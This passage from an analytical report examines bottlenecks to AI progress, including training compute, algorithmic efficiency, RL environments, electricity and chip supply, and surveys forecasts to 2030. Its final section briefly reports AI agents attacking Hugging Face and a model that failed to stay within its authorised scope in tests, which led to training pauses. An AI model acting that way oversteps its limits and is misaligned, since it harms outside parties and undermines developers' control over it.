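| MIRI researcher, December 2025 | 16–60 | Catching up with a capability that another model already has |

If the compute needed for training falls by a factor of 3 each year, it falls by a factor of 27 over three years. At a factor of 10 each year, it falls by a factor of 1,000. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The pretraining estimates leave out improvements in fine-tuning and RL. Catching up is probably easier than being first, because a follower knows that the goal is possible and may be able to train on the leader's answers. The MIRI estimate is therefore a better guide to how soon an existing capability can be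 reproduced with little compute than to how soon a new one appears.

Measured rates of algorithmic progress also include some of the gains from better data. A model trained on cleaner text reaches the same performance with less computation, so the improvement looks like a better algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge arguing that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. They think that filtering pretraining text gives a one-time gain, while developers may be able to keep increasing the supply of post-training data, including RL environments. If Millidge is right, a shortage of good tasks would also slow measured algorithmic progress.

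Gundlach and colleagues found that methods have improved faster for large models than for small ones. Past progress may therefore have depended on growing computation. The usual model multiplies the quality of methods, A, by training computation, T, so better methods always help:

capability = A × T

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

In this version, a method is useful only if the developer has enough computation to use it. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. If the second model were closer to the truth, progress in methods would stall soon after the supply of chips stopped growing. But another explanation for the finding is that developers expected to have more chips each year, so they had little reason to look for methods that work best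 on a fixed number. They might find such methods if the supply stopped growing.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A new training method may look good on paper and fail in practice, so developers test it on chips. If careful thought can replace many of these tests, a shortage of chips matters less. The formula from the first section, which economists call a constant-elasticity production function, can describe this too:

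F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is computation for research, L is research labour by people or AI systems, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, replaces ρ in the earlier version, with σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computation, a cost-minimising developer raises its ratio of computation to labour by σ%.

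The inputs are substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one. If γ = ½ and research starts with one unit of each input, multiplying labour by 100 increases research effort about 30-fold when σ is 2, but less than twofold when σ is ½.

Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this function to ask whether AI systems that do research could improve their own methods explosively with a fixed number of chips. They assume that:

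growth in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here A is the quality of methods, growth in A is the amount gained per unit of time, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones, and λ allows for researchers getting in one another's way. Better methods let the same chips run more AI researchers, which increases L. If σ is above one, explosive growth requires φ + λ to exceed one, which earlier research found possible. If σ is below one, the shortage of chips limits how large F can get, and explosive growth requires φ alone to exceed one. Whitfill and Wu find such a high φ implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without any AI.

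The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computation and researchers, is based on 27 yearly observations of four leading developers. From 2014 to 2024, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the developers used far more of it per researcher. The resulting estimate is 2.58, which suggests that computation and researchers are strong substitutes.

The other version counts experiments near the scale of the best current models instead of raw computation. Suppose the price of computation falls tenfold while the largest models use 100 times as much of it. A full-scale experiment then costs ten times as much as before. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as companies do when an input is essential. The estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values,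 but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computation, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption implies that a company could run the same number of full-scale experiments every year, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate, which is the evidence for substitutes, depends on how they calculated the price of computation. A different method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

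The main disagreement is whether small experiments predict results at full scale. If they do, researchers can test many ideas on few chips. Khatri and colleagues used RL curves to predict the later part of a long run from its first half, which shows that such predictions sometimes work, but Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that some improvements appear only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues propose that developers give research teams random amounts of labour and computation and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they also suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

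### AI systems that do AI research

Developers already use AI systems to write code, run experiments and improve training methods. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, found improvements that shortened the training of language models by 1%. Better models could then help to build still better ones, even if the supply of chips and people stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration if progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training computation. It requires:

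return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of methods on capability > 1

The analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. It assumes that tripling either training computation or algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points, based on the past relationship between computation and the index. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The loop in which better AI speeds up AI research would then sustain itself if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive.

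Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% per point, well below 15%, which would require staff to be about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration is probably not yet self-sustaining, though the effect per point seems to be growing.

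The threshold depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is 3 a year in the original calculation. If research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 9% at a rate of 6 and about 7% at a rate of 10. The survey figure would be at or above these thresholds, but it is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and their work is only part of research. If labour makes up a third of research spending and the inputs combine in proportion to their costs, a fourfold gain for staff raises total research effort by only 59%, or about 3% a point. At that figure, the conclusion holds at all three rates.

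Newer evidence suggests AI's role in research is growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This figure doesn't measure how much faster research became. The increase also means that research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the calculated return to research.

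AI systems that do research could replace scarce human labour more easily than scarce chips, because they run on chips themselves and may need more for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI takes over research tasks as it becomes cheaper to run and able to do more of them. It deliberately leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, so it can show when a shortage of human researchers would stop limiting progress, but not when a shortage of chips would. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models companies that learn from one another, and finds that these shared improvements can make progress across the industry feed on itself even when no single company's progress does.

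An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated nearly all of the computation in that process, the total would fall by no more than half. AI helps most with tasks where a program can quickly check the result, such as making code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help less with designing new model architectures, where checking an idea takes more time and computation.

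## Which limit binds first, and what forecasts make of it

Electricity supply and training data are hard to compare directly, so in August 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow in 2030. It expected electricity to run short first and chips second, but still thought a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

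### Four limits in one unit

For chips, the conversion is simple:

largest run = chips × operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training

An H100 can carry out about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. If 20 million of them ran at 40% of that speed for five months, they would complete about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Epoch AI also estimated how many chips the available electricity could run. It put American data-centre capacity at 40 GW and assumed it would grow 15% a year, to about 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest company might control a third of that and devote 80% of its share, about 8 GW, to one training run.

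The data limit comes from the Chinchilla rule, which scales a model's parameters in proportion to its training data. The web held about 30 times as much text as the largest training set of 2024, so a developer that used all of it could train a model with 30 times the parameters. That would take 900 times the computation, or about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI judged a larger run feasible, but its conclusion depends on images, video or generated text making up the difference.

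| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | Whether one site can get 5 GW |
| Electricity across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Growth in capacity, and one company's share of it |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Growth in packaging and high-bandwidth memory |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | How much text an image or a second of video can replace |
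| Delays between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | How much text each update can use |

Several uncertain limits together restrict progress more than any one does alone. If power and chips each had an independent 80% chance of allowing a given training run, there would be only a 64% chance that both allowed it. Epoch AI assumed that the two supplies tend to grow together, because a company that buys more chips also arranges more power. This correlation makes the effect smaller.

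The reason for putting electricity first was delay, not cost. New transmission lines took about ten years to build, and connecting a power plant to the grid took about five. Building and running gas plants for a cluster of H100s would have added about 20% to the cost of the chips, rising to 40% by 2030. Epoch AI also thought the power shortage might be easier to relieve than the chip shortage, because many companies can build power plants and few can make advanced chips.

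### What the comparison left out

The 2024 comparison does not include RL tasks and environments as a limit. It treats data quality as the share of web pages to discard and leaves out how often labels and graders are wrong. A developer with enough chips for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP might still lack good tasks to train on.

It also left little computing power for customers and experiments. A company that devotes 80% of its chips to one run has only 20% left for everything else, while serving customers alone took about 40% of Anthropic's computing budget in 2025.

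The 2024 analysis assumed that one run could use about 26% of the available AI chips. In *AI in 2030*, published a year later, Epoch AI estimated that a frontier run was using about 2.5% of installed capacity. If that share never rose, the limits from chips and power would be about ten times lower, and the range for power across several sites would be 2 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But developers can raise the share, so their largest runs can grow faster than the world's supply of chips for some years.

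### The forecast after two years

The largest training runs had reached about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by August 2024. Epoch AI projected fourfold annual growth, which would have brought them to 2 × 10²⁶ in 2025. The largest known run that year, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI. Training compute would then have to grow about 3.3-fold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ in 2030. Outsiders cannot tell whether the runs of 2026 kept up with that rate.

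Chip supply has also been close to the forecast. Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips produced to grow by 30–100% a year and new chips to get 44% faster each year, which together would make new computing capacity grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. It has measured growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It found signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

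AI power capacity in the United States has probably grown faster than expected, even though the power industry has been slower than expected. In 2024 Epoch AI assumed that a gas plant would take under two years to build and a transformer up to two years to arrive. PJM now reports three to four years for each. Temporary turbines, piston engines and spare capacity on the grid have probably made up much of the difference.

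Single sites are growing especially fast. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 GW of power and the computing capacity of 700,000 H100s. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a single site would reach 20 million H100 equivalents in under three years. Even if chips became 28–40% more efficient each year, that site would need 12–16 GW. Epoch AI doubted in 2024 that a local grid or on-site plant could supply more than 10 GW to one training network, so either the largest site's capacity will have to grow more slowly or the largest runs will have to draw power from several regions.

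### The limits side by side

The next table applies the three tests for a bottleneck (price, delays and substitutes). The lead times for chips come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) repeats an Epoch AI estimate that computing accounts for 57–70% of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. That share includes electricity, so the rows overlap.

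| Limit | Lead time | Share of cost | Price far above cost? | Delayed projects? | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL tasks and environments | Not known | Perhaps 2–10% | For some small sellers; Mercor's gross margin is 33% | One seller could not serve all its customers | Generated tasks, mainly for coding and routine office work |
| Correct labels and graders | Hours to days of expert work per hard problem | Part of the cost of tasks | Not known | No public cases | AI-assisted review; extra rollouts for random errors only |
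| Pretraining text | Nobody can supply much more | Not known | No clear market price | No public cases | Repetition, generated text, images and video |
| Electricity | Up to seven years from the grid; sometimes months on site | About a sixth of a site's capital cost, for an off-grid plant | PJM's auction price is at its cap | Oracle's New Mexico campus; long waits in Virginia | On-site plants and flexible use |
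| Chips and memory | Half a year to buy; two years to upgrade a factory; four to five to build one | Most of the 57–70% for computing | SK Hynix's operating margin is 80% | Few public cases in AI; fewer PCs and phones | Better methods |
| Researchers and methods | Unpredictable | Part of the remaining 30–43% | Not known | Hard to observe | More experiments or AI researchers, though how far they help is disputed |

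The range for RL tasks is based on the $1 billion a year that Anthropic had discussed spending on environments, which would have been about a tenth of its total spending in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, so $1 billion would have been about 2.5% of that.

Prices suggest that chips, especially memory, are now scarcer than electricity for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that hourly GPU prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. A developer without a grid connection can often buy engines or turbines to generate its own power, but one short of memory can only outbid other buyers or wait for new factories. In 2024, Epoch AI expected electricity to be the tighter limit.

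Electricity can still be the first limit at a particular site. A shortage of it may also hide some of the demand for chips, because a company that cannot power a building has less reason to buy chips for it. Investors' worries about SK Hynix, which stem partly from delays in building data centres, fit this explanation.

Which limit binds first also depends on what a developer wants a model to learn. For coding, the developer can generate large numbers of tasks with tests, so it will probably run out of chips first. For legal or business advice, it may run out of reliable graders before chips.

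### What slower growth would cost

Forecasters often combine computation and methods by multiplying their growth rates. If training computation grows fivefold a year and better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, effective computation grows 15-fold a year (5 × 3).

Suppose a power shortage holds the growth in computation to twofold. Effective computation then grows sixfold. Benchmark scores tend to rise by similar amounts each time computation is multiplied by the same factor, so the right comparison uses logarithms:

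log 6 / log 15 ≈ 0.66

Progress continues at about 66% of its former pace. If chips became 40% more efficient, the power supply would need to grow by only about 43% a year to support that pace.

If a developer's computation stops growing for a year, its methods still improve threefold. It makes log 3 / log 15, or about 0.4, of a normal year's progress, and so loses about 0.6 of a year. This result depends on how fast methods improve.

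| Yearly improvement in methods | Pace if computation doubles instead of growing fivefold | Progress lost in a one-year standstill |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 55% | 0.8 years |
| 3 times | 66% | 0.6 years |
| 10 times | 77% | 0.4 years |

The calculation assumes that methods improve just as fast with fewer chips. They may improve more slowly, because researchers use chips to test ideas, and estimates conflict on how far researchers can substitute for experiments. If the improvement in methods also fell to twofold, effective computation would grow only fourfold and progress would continue at 51% of its former pace.

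This effect might take time to appear. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding chips and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Researchers would still have ideas to try on their existing chips and would learn to use those chips better. The estimate for a one-year standstill may therefore be about right, but the same calculation would understate the effect of a shortage lasting several years.

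The calculation also assumes that a developer can use extra computation well. If its tasks are too easy or its graders are wrong, fivefold growth in computation brings less progress than the formula implies, and losing some of that growth reduces progress by less. AI systems that speed up research could raise the improvement in methods above threefold just when the supply of chips slows.

Growth in training computation can slow even without a shortage. Training runs for frontier language models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and runs longer than about nine months probably don't make economic sense. If the trend continued, runs would reach that length around 2027. If they then stopped lengthening and nothing else made up the difference, computation would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and the overall pace would fall to 88% of its previous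 level. But *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs had already settled at about two months, in which case the slowdown would be smaller because less of the growth comes from longer runs.

### When the largest buyers run out of room

OpenAI and Anthropic have partly avoided the chip shortage by taking a larger share of the supply. In a May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that they used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Because its chips also improved, its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, while the world's grew about threefold.

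If the two companies started with 20% of world capacity and their own capacity grew fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, they would hold about 80% within five years. If world capacity grew only 2.5-fold a year, as recent chip sales suggest, they would reach that share in three. After that, they could grow little faster than the whole industry. If methods improved threefold a year, a slowdown in the companies' growth from fourfold to 2.5-fold would reduce progress to 81% of its former pace.

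Keeping the whole industry growing fourfold a year would require capital spending to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030. Even if spending grew 70% a year, the recent rate at the largest cloud companies, it would reach nearly $5 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks the faster path would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy. It does not expect progress to stop in 2029, because companies that spend the same amount each year still add chips, and the chips still improve.

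Money does not seem to be the immediate limit, a conclusion Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) draws from Anthropic's expansion. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that five of the largest cloud companies were on track to spend more on capital projects than their operations brought in during the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow the difference for a while, as long as lenders expect AI revenue to keep growing.

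Serving customers also competes with training for chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world can generate is growing three- to fourfold a year and demand for them about tenfold. *AI in 2030* gives a reason to think that training will still keep a large share of computation. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of computation for training and 100 for serving customers. If a model trained with ten times the computation can give equally good answers with a tenth of the computation, the developer can use 10 units for each, or 20 in total instead of 101. This saving depends on further training continuing to reduce the computation needed per answer. The developer may still run short of chips if better answers attract more customers.

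### What forecasters conclude

*AI in 2030* projects that computing, investment, data and power will keep growing to 2030. The largest training run would then take about 10²⁹ FLOP and 10 GW, on a cluster costing around $200 billion. According to Epoch AI, the most credible reasons that growth could depart from the trend are a change in investors' confidence, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research. Epoch AI also says that runs of more than a few gigawatts may be too hard to organise by 2030.

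That forecast assumed that developers' revenue would keep growing about threefold a year. Revenue has so far grown faster. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 alone, from $9 billion to $30 billion.

In its analysis of lead times, Epoch AI expects growth to slow sooner, because larger projects take longer and investors want to see returns before paying for the next one. Its best guess is that each tenfold increase in computation adds about a year to the lead time, although its caveats imply eight months. The trend would produce a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with these delays it would arrive around 2035. The largest training runs could keep growing fivefold for another year or two if developers moved chips to them from other work.

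Spending does not yet show this slowdown. When Epoch AI made the argument, OpenAI's computing spending had grown 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2025. By November 2026, Epoch AI put the growth at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Anthropic has also made very large commitments it cannot cancel, so its backers have not waited to see the return on each step. The longer lead times of factories and power plants could still slow growth later, because spending more this year does not get a company a new factory any sooner.

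*Slowdown After 2028* (2025) bases its forecast on the cost of the largest training systems, which would rise from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026, $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. It describes the 2028 figure as barely plausible and the 2030 figure as out of reach unless AI has been a transformative commercial success by then. The data centre at New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, so spending on single sites has kept up with this projection.

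The essay projects that once spending stops growing, training computation will grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase that it projects for 2022–2028 would then take another 22 years. If methods still improved threefold a year, overall progress would continue at about 61% of its former pace, slowing much less than computation.

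A commenter thought 1.4-fold was too low and estimated about 1.6-fold, because factories would keep expanding and chipmakers would have to accept smaller profits. The essay's author replied that lower profits would save less than three of the 22 years. Another commenter expected chip factories to reach their limits around 2028, so a slowdown might come even if investors remained willing to spend. He thought a slowdown in computation by 2029 would become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032.

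The philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown earlier, predicting "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and computing. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, see faster progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they estimate that AI systems' time horizon doubles every 4–4.5 months. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, found that they doubled about every seven months in 2019–2025.

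At the faster rate, the time horizon grows six- to eightfold a year. But METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and the best models had reached that length by spring 2026, so the measurements are little help in judging whether growth has slowed since then.

### Whether progress has slowed

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no clear slowdown through September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI estimates the trend at 14–15 points a year.

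Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling effective computation adds about 7 points, which gives a rough idea of what a slowdown would look like. Growth of 15-fold a year would add about 17 points a year, sixfold growth about 11, and a standstill in computation about 7. The observed gains are much closer to 17. This is a weak test of the formula, because the 7-point figure comes from the same kind of past data, but a sustained fall to 11 points a year should be visible.

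The index can overstate progress because benchmark scores can improve faster than models' ability to do useful work. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores, but when Epoch AI tried them on its own work, neither met the standard it sets for employees. Epoch AI also changed how it calculates the index that month, so newer scores may not be comparable with the series through September.

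Progress might have been faster without shortages, even if the trend is steady. Past progress already reflects the inputs that developers had, as Redwood Research argues about environments. Because progress lags behind computation, a shortage that began in 2026 might not appear in the index until later.

### Pauses that developers chose

Developers also held back some training in 2026 for reasons unrelated to supply. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some RL training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported pausing its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Anthropic had already built those environments, so the pause reduced its supply of practice tasks without a shortage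 of people to make them.

In late September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a wider pause on training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Nevertheless, by 17 November Epoch AI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Short pauses are hard to detect in measures of progress. By the formula, if all training stopped for two weeks while research on methods continued, about eight days of progress would be lost. That is less than half a point on the index, about as much as the score of OpenAI's o1 model rose between two editions of Epoch AI's own table.

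A long pause would also leave a company with more computing capacity than a long shortage would. The chips and power plants it has ordered keep arriving during a pause, so they are available when it resumes, whereas after a year's shortage it has only the capacity it started with.
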